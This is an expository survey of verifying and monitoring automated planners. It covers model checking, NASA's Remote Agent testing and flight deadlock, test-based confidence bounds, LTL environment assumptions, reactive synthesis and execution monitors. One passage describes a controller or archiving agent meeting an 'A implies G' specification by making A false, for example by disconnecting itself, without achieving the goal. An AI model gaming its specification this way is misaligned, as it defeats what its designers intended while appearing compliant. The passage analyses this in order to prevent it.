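A model checker explores the states that a model can reach and looks for one that breaks a given rule. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there, so the model's author can see what went wrong. *Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling* (Bensalem, Havelund and Orlandini, 2014) surveys work that combines the two fields and notes that researchers have used verification tools to make plans and planners to verify ordinary software.

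In 1998, Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried model checking on a small planning model of an autonomous robot. The model consisted of many interlocking constraints, whose combined effect was hard to see by reading them. They translated it by hand for three model checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi, and found several flaws that testing had missed. According to Pecheur, SMV needed 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi needed about 30. Spin and Murphi had to list states one at a time, and there were very many states because so many different things could happen at each step. SMV avoids this by using compact formulas like those of the planner MBP.

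None of the three checkers could handle the model's timing information, so Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund used UPPAAL, a checker that has clocks, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*. In their example, a rover waits at its spacecraft for up to 10 units of time, drives to a rock in 5 to 20 units, and picks it up in 3 to 9. It has the rock after at least $0+5+3=8$ units and at most $10+20+9=39$. UPPAAL confirmed that the rover can get the rock, and its sequence of steps matched the planner's plan. But UPPAAL and the planner both relied on the designer's durations. If soft sand doubled the driving time, both would be wrong in the same way. Khatib and colleagues also found that complete planning models were too complex to translate, and planned to work with simplified versions.

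Model checking is good at finding constraints that the author forgot. If two activities must never overlap and the checker finds a run in which they do, a constraint is missing from the model.

The checker is much worse at finding forgotten outcomes. Suppose the designer of the archive model asks whether the agent can ever reach a state in which neither place holds a complete report. The checker finds no such state, because the model has no dropped connection that could lead to one. Leaving out an outcome never adds reachable states, so an omission can't make a checker report that something bad may happen. The result will reassure a designer who has not thought of dropped connections, though one who knows that connections drop will see from it that the model is incomplete.

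Model checkers also raise false alarms. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) point out that a checker may find a violation that no sound planner would produce while planning for a goal. They address this by taking the planning goal into account when checking the model.

*PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) uses the planner itself to check the model. It starts from *flight rules*, a mission's safety conditions, such as a rule that a rover must store all its instruments before it moves. The paper reports that engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center were checking planning models against such rules by hand, relying on their own knowledge of the mission.

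A rover that never moves obeys the rule about instruments, so checking that the model satisfies the rule isn't enough. PDVer therefore turns each rule into several additional planning goals. Each goal requires a run in which changing one particular condition alone would break the rule. Other tests require behaviour that should be impossible. If the planner finds a plan for one of these, the model contains an error.

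If the planner finds no plan, the result is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be impossible or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. Raimondi and colleagues consider this potentially the most critical situation, because engineers could mistake a failed search for proof that the model rules out the behaviour. Engineers could also mistake a failed search for evidence of an error in the model. In a test with a rover, the planner found no plan for a goal that covered every location, but found one when the researchers restricted the goal to a location the rover visits, so the first failure did not mean that the model contained an error.

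### Does the model match a reference model?

If a trusted model of the same system already exists, the designer can compare the new one with it. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) calls two models *functionally equivalent* if they can be used to solve the same set of planning problems, even if the plans differ.

D-VAL, a program by Shrinah and colleagues, first removes redundant actions, whose effects a sequence of other actions can produce. It then uses a logic solver to look for a way to match the facts in one model with the facts in the other. Shrinah and colleagues tested D-VAL on 75 comparisons based on 13 models from planning competitions, and each took less than 43 seconds. If a model has two or more actions with the same effects, D-VAL can sometimes prove that the two models are equivalent but can never disprove it.

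D-VAL can compare two models only if each action has a single result and both models have the same number of kinds of fact. If the designer corrected the archive model by adding a variable for other files, D-VAL could not compare the corrected model with the original.

Equivalent models can also lead to plans of very different quality. Suppose one model of the archive has an additional action, *replace*, which is supposed to do in one step what *purge* and *move* do together. D-VAL would remove *replace* as redundant and could report that the two models are equivalent. But a planner would choose *replace* because it makes the plan shorter. If *replace* sometimes corrupts reports in reality, the planner would produce an unsafe plan from the model that includes it and a safe plan from the other.

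Shrinah and colleagues suggest using equivalence to test programs that learn planning models. A tester generates plans from a hand-written model, gives them to the learning program, and checks whether it recovers a model equivalent to the original. Testers can score planning models written by language models against a reference in the same way, but the score measures agreement with the reference. If the reference omits dropped connections, a generated model that also omits them can get a perfect score, while a more accurate one that includes them may score lower. To measure how well either model fits the archive, the tester has to compare the model's predictions with what the archive does.

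### Testing the Remote Agent planner

Engineers usually test planners by running them on many examples, according to *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, a NASA paper. One well-documented case is the planner in Remote Agent, a program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in May 1999. Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner decided what the spacecraft should do, the executive issued the commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone monitored the hardware.

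In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Ben Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested a spacecraft's planner. The planner could fail by not finding a plan in time or by producing an incorrect one. They described its inputs with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the camera's state and the time the spacecraft needed to turn. There were far too many combinations to test them all, so they changed one parameter at a time from a standard mission in one set of tests and covered every pair of chosen values in another. Running and analysing 289 tests took six weeks of work.

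A program checked each plan and confirmed that it followed the planner's model, but Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself". They therefore wrote a separate set of requirements in logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review an English version.

An engineer who knows the spacecraft can point out a missing outcome, or even a missing variable, that automatic checks would not catch. But experts also forget things, and McCarthy's argument about the boat applies to them too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements may have been incomplete and that the English version may not have matched the logic.

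The two systematic sets of tests found 88% of the known bugs that caused incorrect plans or prevented the planner from finding a plan in time, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's search program and its connections to other software. Testing pairs of values could also miss bugs that depended on three values. The team found one such bug by chance, which arose only with certain combinations of the engine's starting time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of a turn.

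Some tests also wrongly assumed that the spacecraft's turns would take at most 20 minutes, when they could take more than an hour. More tests with turns of up to 20 minutes would not have revealed the mistake.

The team ran tests on several systems, from simulators on ordinary computers to spare flight hardware. The simplest simulators reproduced little more than the messages between programs and their delays, but they ran much faster than real time. On one of the most realistic systems, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that the team tried the widest range of unusual situations on the simple simulators and used the most realistic systems mainly for normal ones. Since a simulator lacks whatever its designers left out, most of the tests of unusual situations had little chance of revealing an outcome missing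 from the planning model.

The planner made no errors in flight, but Smith and colleagues thought their tests had probably left gaps. They had no objective way to measure how much of the model the tests had covered.

### Comparing the model with logs

Logs of earlier runs can show what a system really does. If a log records action $a_t$ and the real states $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ before and after it, the designer can check whether

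$$\alpha(w_{t+1}) \in R(\alpha(w_t), a_t)$$

An execution monitor can make the same comparison while the agent is running. If the log is accurate, a single step that fails this test proves that the model is missing an outcome or wrongly treats the action as impossible. A log may also contain information that the model lacks. If the archive's log lists the contents of every file, a person reading it could discover that last year's report has disappeared, even though the model has no variable for that report.

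A log covers only what happened during recording. If the disk never filled up, the log contains nothing about purging. Logs from a simulator have the same limits as the simulator.

Pecheur describes how a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory put about 60 logs of Remote Agent tests into a database and wrote queries to check them against flight rules and requirements on the flow of messages. Each query took about two minutes, and the group found no violations. The queries checked how Remote Agent behaved in the tests. To find outcomes missing from the planner's model, the group would have had to compare the model with logs of what the spacecraft itself did.

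### The deadlock in flight

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues used Spin to analyse part of the executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. They found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the timing errors.

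One of these was in a program that monitors the spacecraft's condition. It checks whether anything new has happened and, if not, sleeps until the next signal. If a signal arrives after the check but before the program sleeps, the program misses it and goes to sleep anyway.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of May 17, 1999. By seven o'clock the next morning, it had failed to turn off the ion engine as planned. The executive was deadlocked. One of its tasks had missed a signal in the way just described, so that task and another were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The error was in a part of the executive written after the 1997 analysis, and it had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing the whole system.

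The team stopped the experiment after achieving about 70% of its objectives and completed the rest on Friday with a shorter set of tasks. Meanwhile, Havelund's group tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997. The others modelled this code and found the deadlock by Sunday morning.

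The error was in the executive, the program that carried out the plans, so checking the planner's model could not have revealed it. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive did not carry out the next step of the plan. This violated the transfer condition's requirement that the agent can execute each action.

The assumption that the agent reads the state correctly also failed on Friday, when a message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent. The agent's record of the engine's state then differed from the real one, but this time the mistake did no harm.

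Formal analysis of a program also depends on a simplified model. In Pecheur's example, a property holds in a model with four components but may fail in a system with five. Havelund and colleagues simplified the executive without proving that their model kept all its errors. They found only real errors but may have missed others.

### What successful tests can prove

Suppose that an agent performs 1,000 actions on the real system and the result is on the model's list every time. If each action has an independent probability $p$ of producing an unlisted outcome, the probability of 1,000 successful checks is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is exactly 5% when

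$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If the true rate were higher, a perfect result would be less likely than that. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3% per step. At that rate, the chance that a 200-step plan stays inside the model is

$$(1 - 0.003)^{200} \approx 0.55$$

If 1,000 test steps all match the model, the model may be perfect, but the test cannot rule out that almost half of all 200-step runs would produce an outcome the model omits.

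More generally, after $n$ steps without an unlisted outcome, the lower bound for a plan of $m$ steps is $0.05^{m/n}$. The archive's three-step plan has a bound of about 0.99 after 1,000 steps. The tester would need about 60,000 such steps to get the same bound for a 200-step plan.

The tester can count complete runs instead of steps, which avoids assuming that the steps within a run are independent. A thousand steps make only five runs of a 200-step plan. If the runs are independent and all five stay inside the model, the bound is $0.05^{1/5}$, which is again about 0.55.

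Both calculations require the tests to resemble the situations in which the agent will work. Suppose again that some archives drop every connection and others never do, and that all 1,000 steps were run on one archive. The tester then has a sample of one archive, which shows with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of archives are free of the fault.

The limit on unlisted outcomes also depends on how often each action was tested. If only ten of the 1,000 actions were purges, their success limits the rate of unlisted outcomes for *purge* to about 26%, not 0.3%. The overall figure may therefore greatly understate the risk of a plan with many purges. Changing the task can also make earlier tests less relevant. Smith and colleagues found that when the Remote Agent mission was shortened from six days to two, the tighter schedule caused the planner to run out of time in new situations.

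The bound also covers only outcomes the tester would notice. If nobody checks the other files in the archive, a *move* that overwrites last year's report is recorded as a success.

The Remote Agent deadlock depended on conditions that differed between the tests and the flight. It had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, but occurred within a day in space. Havelund and colleagues explain that errors of this kind depend on the exact timing of tasks, which varies with the operating system and the other programs running. Successful runs on the ground could therefore show that the deadlock was rare there, but even a very large number of them could not show that it would be rare on the spacecraft.

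## How can assumptions about the environment be stated so that their violation is detectable?

An outcome model rules out everything it does not list, so most of the assumptions behind a plan are never written down. A designer can instead state an *environment assumption* $A$ and prove that the plan achieves the goal $G$ if the environment satisfies $A$. The agent can then check $A$ while it carries out the plan, provided that a violation would show up in what it observes.

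In the archive example, there was no longer a strong plan once another user could refill the disk after a purge. If the designer assumes that nobody else writes to the archive while the agent works, the three-step plan is strong again. The guarantee covers no more cases than it did before the designer thought of the other user, but the agent now has a specific condition to watch.

### Assumptions as formulas

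Designers often write such assumptions in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, $\Diamond p$ that it holds now or at some later step, and $\bigcirc p$ that it holds at the next step. Here are three possible assumptions about the archive:

$$\Box(\text{agent working} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{other user writes})$$

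$$\Box(\text{space free} \wedge \text{move} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{archived})$$

$$\Box(\text{disk full} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{space free})$$

The top formula means that nobody else writes to the archive while the agent works. The middle one, an entry from the outcome model, means that whenever there is space and the agent moves the report, the report is in the archive at the next step. The bottom one means that whenever the disk is full, it eventually has space again.

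*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn any outcome model into a single LTL formula. The formula requires the environment to keep to the listed outcomes only until the agent performs an inapplicable action, after which any outcome is allowed. Fairness is also an LTL assumption, so strong and strong-cyclic planning become the same problem with different assumptions.

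A formula such as "the agent eventually purges the disk" cannot serve as an assumption about the environment, because the agent may decide never to purge it. Aminof and colleagues therefore accept a formula only if the environment has a *strategy* that guarantees it whatever the agent does. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move from everything that has happened so far. The agent's strategy must then achieve the goal against every environment strategy that guarantees the assumption.

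A planner can also choose the assumptions itself. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith (2013) consider someone leaving the office who cannot find out whether the subway is running. Walking home is the only plan that works in either case. Their planner takes a list of facts it may assume and returns a plan with the assumptions needed at each step. Here it assumes that the subway will be running when the traveller boards. Including the step is useful for monitoring because it shows when the assumption matters.

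Such a planner could also assume that the traveller is already at home. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues admit that limiting which facts the planner may assume might not prevent this, so they also let the designer prefer some assumptions to others. Their complexity results show why a designer might allow too many assumptions. If the planner may assume any fact that is uncertain at the start, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning, whereas allowing none of these assumptions makes it EXPSPACE-complete, which is generally much harder.

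### Which assumptions can a finite run refute?

"Nobody else writes to the archive" is a *safety* assumption, which means any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. But no log, however long, can contradict the assumption that "a full disk always has space again sooner or later", because even if the disk has been full for a week, somebody may still clear it tomorrow. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that an observer still waiting for an event may just not have waited long enough.

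| Assumption | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else writes while the agent works | yes, at the first such write | only once the work is over |
| Somebody clears the disk at least once | no | yes, when it happens |
| A full disk always has space again later | no | no |

An agent that follows a strong-cyclic plan can retry a million times without observing that its fairness assumption is false, because it cannot distinguish a broken power button from a working one that has repeatedly failed by chance.

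A deadline turns an "eventually" assumption into a safety assumption. The designer could assume that a full disk has space again within ten steps:

$$\Box(\text{disk full} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 10}\,\text{space free})$$

If the disk is still full after ten steps, the assumption is false and the agent can stop waiting. But the deadline makes the assumption stronger. If somebody clears the disk at the twelfth step, that satisfies the original assumption but violates this one. A short deadline therefore causes false alarms, and a long one delays the agent's reaction to a real problem.

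Much of the research focuses on safety assumptions. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses only safety assumptions, which it describes as an extension of nondeterministic planning models. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) presents a system that automatically builds a monitor for a robot's safety assumptions and relaxes any that the environment violates. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) also allows assumptions like the one in the middle row, that the environment will reach some condition.

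### Violations that the agent cannot see

The agent may be unable to detect a violation even when it happens at a definite moment. Suppose *move* runs in the background and gives no reply, and the agent cannot see what other users do. The agent purges the disk and then starts the move. If another user fills the disk between these two steps, the report never arrives, but the agent observes exactly what it would have if the move had succeeded.

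The agent can avoid this by adding a *list* action, which shows the files in the archive.

| Other user's action after the purge | Result | Observed after *move* | Observed after *list* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | archived | nothing | report present |
| saves a small file | archived | nothing | report present |
| fills the disk | not archived | nothing | report missing |

Albore and Bertoli (2004), in *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains*, define the property that the longer plan has and the shorter one lacks. A *safe assumption-based plan* succeeds whenever the assumption holds, and a monitor can detect every failure of the assumption that endangers the plan's success. Put in terms of observations, if $r$ is a run in which the assumption fails and the plan fails with it, and $r'$ is any run in which the assumption holds, then

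$$\text{obs}(r) \neq \text{obs}(r')$$

The monitor may miss a harmless violation, such as the small file. Without *list*, the agent must either trust every move and sometimes leave a report behind, or replan after every move because it can never rule out a violation. With *list*, it replans only when the report is missing.

To find such a plan, a planner can track two sets of states: those that are possible if the assumption holds, and those that are possible whether or not it holds. After the silent *move*, the first set contains only "archived", while the second also contains "not archived". The agent could not tell these states apart, so the planner has to add an action whose result distinguishes them. If the agent had no permission to list files and no other way to check, there would be no safe plan under this assumption.

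Albore and Bertoli extended an existing planner to produce safe plans and compared it with assumption-based planning without the safety requirement. Safe planning minimized the need for replanning, and the planner still generated plans efficiently.

The 2004 paper required assumptions to be written in a simple language, but *Safe LTL Assumption-Based Planning* (Albore and Bertoli, 2006) allowed LTL. Its planner searches forward from the start to build branching plans, using the assumptions to limit the search. While the agent carries out the plan, the monitor must always be able to tell whether the environment is behaving in one of the ways the plan provides for. In the experiments, this safety requirement prevented needless, time-consuming replanning and had little effect on planning time, while LTL assumptions made planning much more efficient.

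The monitor's guarantee still depends on the outcome model, because the planner can compare only the runs in that model. If a dropped connection leaves a truncated report in the archive and *list* shows only file names, the report appears to be present, so the agent will not notice the failure even though the plan is safe by definition.

### Achieving "A implies G" by making A false

In *reactive synthesis*, a program computes a controller from a logical specification. The controller, which might run a lift or manage access to a shared device, must keep responding to its environment indefinitely. The usual specification is $A \rightarrow G$, where $G$ now stands for everything the controller must guarantee. This implication is also true whenever $A$ is false.

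Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise without winning, by injuring one of the team's players.

In their example, a controller has to grant requests. The assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that a grant follows every request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment can either wait forever, and so make only finitely many requests, or repeat the request before receiving a grant. The assumption is false either way, so the implication from assumption to guarantee is true.

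The archiving agent could do something similar if it could disconnect itself from the network. Suppose the designer specifies that if the connection never drops, the agent archives the report. The agent can satisfy this specification by disconnecting, without archiving the report.

Aminof and colleagues' rule for assumptions excludes this specification, because the environment cannot keep the connection up if the agent disconnects. The designer could instead assume that the connection never drops unless the agent disconnects it. The environment can satisfy this assumption whatever the agent does, so the agent can no longer make it false by disconnecting. Bloem and colleagues discuss the same test under the name "assumption compatibility" and consider it rather strong. For example, it rejects the assumption about requests, even though that assumption might fairly describe a polite user.

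Even with an acceptable assumption, satisfying $A \rightarrow G$ is not the same as achieving $G$ under $A$. Suppose the environment decides whether to send a request, and the agent then decides whether to answer. Let $A$ be "any request gets an answer" and $G$ be "no request gets an answer". The environment cannot force the agent to answer, so it can guarantee $A$ only by sending nothing. Every agent strategy then achieves $G$. But an agent that always answers does not satisfy $A \rightarrow G$, because if a request arrives, $A$ is true and $G$ is false.

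The implication is therefore the stricter requirement, but Aminof and colleagues prove that if some strategy achieves the goal under the assumption, then some strategy also satisfies the implication. A designer can therefore use ordinary synthesis tools for $A \rightarrow G$, as long as the assumption passes the test. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas.

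### Rewarding a controller for more than the implication

The test rules out controllers that force the environment to violate $A$, but it does not constrain what a controller does after a violation. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an air traffic controller that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a controller synthesized from $A \rightarrow G$ may stop serving all the planes, because nothing it does afterward can make the implication false. Ignoring one plane or responding a little late would be better.

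They compare approaches by how desirable each kind of run is. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Run | Plain implication | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ holds, $G$ achieved | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $A$ holds, $G$ not achieved | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $A$ fails, $G$ achieved | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| $A$ fails, $G$ not achieved | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A run in which the assumptions and the guarantees both fail satisfies the plain implication just as well as a run in which both hold. Cooperative synthesis treats such a run as the worst possible outcome, because the "environment" may consist of other parts of the same system, and a component that makes them fail has damaged the whole system.

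One widely used form of synthesis uses a stricter reading of the implication, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment violates a safety assumption. A controller that never grants anything then fails, because it misses its first deadline before the environment has violated an assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant follows *eventually*, the same controller passes again, because it can delay forever without breaking its guarantee at any definite moment.

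Other methods let the controller tolerate some violations. A *$k$-resilient* controller keeps its guarantees if at most $k$ violations of safety assumptions occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. *Robust* synthesis tries to ensure that small violations of the assumptions cause only small lapses in the guarantees, for instance by counting the steps at which each occurs. If two users who should take turns both make a request at once, a robust controller might ignore one of them and then continue normally, whereas a controller built only to satisfy the implication from assumptions to guarantees could ignore every later request. Robust methods usually optimise for the worst case, so the controller may still do less than it could when the environment is less adversarial.

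Bloem and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous controller that checks whether the environment is behaving like an opponent that could defeat it, and alerts a human operator at least a given number of steps before a possible failure. If the environment is harmless, the controller raises no alarm, even though the guarantee is impossible in the worst case.

In *assume-guarantee synthesis*, a program designs two components together. Each must meet its specification alongside any version of the other that meets its own specification. Engineers can then replace one component later, but sometimes no such pair exists even though two particular components would work well together. Bloem and colleagues conclude that each approach they survey has some shortcoming.

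### Best-effort strategies

When no strategy can guarantee the goal, some strategies are still better than others. One strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. A *best-effort strategy* is one that no other strategy dominates. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes how such a strategy behaves at each point in a run:

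- If the agent can guarantee the goal from here, the strategy does so.
- If the goal is possible but depends on the environment, the strategy achieves it if the environment cooperates.
- If the goal is impossible, the strategy picks any applicable action.

Suppose a purge may free nothing, so the archiving agent has no strong plan. An agent that waits forever is not making its best effort, because one that purges and tries again will archive the report in some environments and do no worse in the rest. Once a purge frees some space, the agent can guarantee success, so it must then archive the report.

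A best-effort strategy always exists, and if the agent can guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it. The designer therefore never loses an achievable guarantee by asking for one. According to *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. The paper also tested a method designed for planning models and found only a small overhead compared with computing strong plans.

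However, the definition does not account for probability or damage. Suppose the agent can also *squeeze* the report onto the full disk, and the model lists corruption as a possible result. Squeezing succeeds in some environments where no purge ever frees space, so purging and retrying does not dominate it. Both are best-effort strategies, although squeezing may destroy the report and purging and retrying at worst wastes time.

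The designer can get a better result by separating normal from rare behaviour. In *Synthesizing strategies under expected and exceptional environment behaviors*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) give the agent two models of the environment, one for expected behaviour and one for exceptional behaviour. The agent must guarantee the goal under the first and make its best effort under the second. Aminof and colleagues prove that there is no trade-off between these requirements.

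Suppose the exceptional model also includes every expected environment, and a strategy achieves the goal in all the expected ones. Any strategy that dominates it must also achieve the goal in all of them. The agent can therefore do better in exceptional environments without failing in any expected one.

Suppose the designer lists the corruption caused by *squeeze* as exceptional, and suppose purging always works. Both actions guarantee success in the expected model, but only purging guarantees it in the exceptional model. A best-effort agent therefore purges, even though the worst case is one step longer.

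Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues later solved the problem for more than two models of the environment, even when the models contradict each other, as when two manuals disagree about whether the archive ever deletes old files. The agent makes its best effort under each model separately, and the problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) applies the idea to several agents that form part of each other's environment. In one version, each agent assumes that the others are making their best effort towards their own goals. If $\Sigma_i$ is the set of strategies that agent $i$ may use, $G_i$ is its goal and $\Sigma_{-i}$ contains the strategies of the others, then

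$$\Sigma_i = \text{BE}_i(G_i, \Sigma_{-i})$$

where $\text{BE}_i$ gives the agent's best-effort strategies. The definition is circular, since each set depends on the others, so the solution is the largest collection of sets that satisfies all the equations at once. The paper leaves a detailed study of practical implementation to later work. The approach also requires the designer to know the other agents' goals. If the other user of the archive wants to keep the disk full, an assumption based on a different goal will give the wrong predictions.

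### Assumptions that nobody noticed

Synthesis tools are much better at detecting specifications that demand too much than specifications that leave something out. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) explains that a tool reports when no controller can meet a specification, and may show how the environment would defeat any attempt, but returns a controller without warning when the specification is incomplete. In the paper's example, a controller shares a resource between two processes and must eventually answer every request without ever granting both processes access at once. A controller that alternates between them satisfies this specification, even though it grants access when neither process has requested it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah say that completeness has no formal definition because it depends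 on what the user intended.

When a tool finds no solution, the designer may be tempted to add a convenient assumption, like the earlier one that nobody ever locks a shared channel. Kress-Gazit and Torfah also describe programs that generate such assumptions automatically. These programs work out which assumptions the proof requires, and those assumptions may have little to do with how the environment behaves.

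Tools can also check whether the proof needs an assumption the designer has written. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) describes a program that reports likely errors in a specification. One check removes an assumption and tests whether a controller still exists. If one does, the assumption is superfluous, which may indicate a mistake elsewhere. Ehlers and Raman say that their techniques do not find every problem and cannot detect that an engineer has misunderstood what the system is for.

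This check could be misleading in the archive example. If the outcome model contains no event in which another user fills the disk, the strong plan exists with or without the assumption that nobody else writes to the archive, so the check would mark the assumption as superfluous. A designer who deleted it would remove the only written record that the plan depends on other users, and the monitor would no longer look for their writes.

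A more cautious designer can begin with a model in which any action may lead to any state, and add written assumptions until a plan exists. Aminof and colleagues' 2018 paper shows that this loses nothing, because formulas can express everything in an outcome model. Every assumption the proof uses about the model's variables is then written down. One such assumption could be the formula that a *move* with free space on the disk leads to "archived". If a dropped connection leaves a report incomplete, a monitor that can see this will detect the violation, even if the designer did not think of dropped connections when writing the formula.

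The formula also holds when *move* overwrites last year's report, so the monitor raises no alarm. To write an assumption that protects the old file, the designer would first have to realise that other files matter.

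## How does an agent notice that the world has departed from its model?

Engineers often verify a component before they know where it will run, so they cannot yet check its assumptions about its surroundings. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes monitoring those assumptions after deployment. For a planning agent, an *execution monitor* does this by comparing what the agent observes with what the model allows. A *discrepancy* is an observation that the model rules out.

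### Checking each result against the list

The simplest monitor applies the earlier test for logs while the agent is working. Suppose the agent did action $a$ in state $s$ and now observes a state with description $o$. The monitor raises an alarm unless

$$o \in R(s,a)$$

The table shows what this monitor does after the archiving agent's first *move*, if the agent checks that the files are complete.

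| What happened | What the agent observes | On the list? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disk was full | disk full | yes | no |
| The connection dropped and destroyed the report | no complete report in either place | no | yes |
| The connection dropped but the original survived | back at the start | no | yes |
| The new report overwrote last year's | archived | yes | no |

An agent that follows a strong plan with this monitor either reaches the goal or raises an alarm within the plan's worst-case number of steps, even if the outcome model is incomplete. This is because every result that passes the check brings the agent closer to the goal. The guarantee assumes that the agent observes its state correctly and that each action ends. The alarm may come too late to help, as when the only copy of the report is gone.

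The monitor also needs a time limit, because an action that never ends gives it no outcome to compare with the model. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes an office delivery robot whose trip to an office can end in success, stalled motors, a blocked path or a timeout. The robot also discards observations of changeable facts after a certain time, because a door that was open an hour ago may now be closed.

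Fichtner and colleagues treat explaining a discrepancy as a separate task from detecting it. A robot can observe that it is stuck but not why. It may have lost track of its position, met a person, found a door closed or hit a bump that its sensors cannot detect.

### Which discrepancies matter?

The basic monitor raises an alarm when the connection drops and the original report survives, even though the agent could try again. A more tolerant monitor could ignore any unlisted result from which the plan still has a finite distance to the goal. It would stop the agent if the report were lost, but not if the report were back at the start. However, the agent might then retry forever without triggering an alarm.

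Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute dealt with this problem in the early 1970s while working on a mobile robot called Shakey. A planner called STRIPS produced a fixed sequence of actions, and a program called PLANEX supervised the robot as it carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) first described PLANEX, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how PLANEX selects what the robot does after each action. PLANEX uses a *triangle table*, which records the facts that each step needs and whether they come from the initial state or from an earlier step.

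For each step, the table contains a *kernel*, the set of facts that must already hold for the rest of the plan to work. For a plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the last kernel $K_{n+1}$ contains the facts required by the goal. In slightly simplified form, the others are

$$K_i = \text{needs}(a_i) \cup \big(K_{i+1} \setminus \text{adds}(a_i)\big)$$

A fact belongs to a step's kernel if the step needs it, or if a later step or the goal needs it and the step does not make it true. In one example, a robot has to fetch a box from the next room.

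| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot in room 1, box in room 2, a door between them | go to room 2, push the box to room 1 |
| 2 | robot and box in room 2, a door to room 1 | push the box to room 1 |
| 3 | box in room 1 | nothing |

After every action, PLANEX looks for a true kernel, starting with the last. If somebody has already brought the box to room 1, kernel 3 is true and the robot stops. If the robot fails to get through the door, kernel 1 is still true and the robot tries again. If somebody has moved the box to room 3, which has no door to room 1, no kernel is true and STRIPS must make a new plan. Because PLANEX starts from the end, it also skips unnecessary detours that STRIPS sometimes put into a plan.

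PLANEX ignores facts outside the kernels, which avoids needless alarms but means it can miss damage that the basic monitor would detect. If the archive's designer added a variable for last year's report, the basic monitor would detect that *move* had overwritten the report. A kernel-based monitor would not, unless the goal or a later step required the old report.

*Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) later proposed extending these tables into a programming language for robots. Reasoning backwards from the goal, as in the kernels, is still useful. A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes a 2026 conference paper that uses this approach to learn policies that outperform the best existing planners.

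### Monitoring programs with choices

*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) extended this kind of monitoring from fixed sequences to programs with loops and choices. It uses the *situation calculus*, a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions. When an exogenous event occurs, the monitor simulates the rest of the program from the new situation. If the program can still finish and achieve its goal, the monitor does nothing. Otherwise it starts a recovery procedure.

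In one example, a robot builds a tower of lettered blocks that spells "rome" or "paris" while another agent moves blocks. There is no "p", so the robot builds "rome". The other agent covers one of the two "m" blocks and one of the three "o" blocks. The robot can still finish with the remaining blocks, so it continues. When the other agent covers the last two "o" blocks, the program can no longer finish, and the monitor intervenes.

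One successful continuation is enough here because the robot makes all the choices and each of its actions has only one result. The archiving agent doesn't control whether the disk is full, so its monitor would have to check that the plan still works for every listed outcome.

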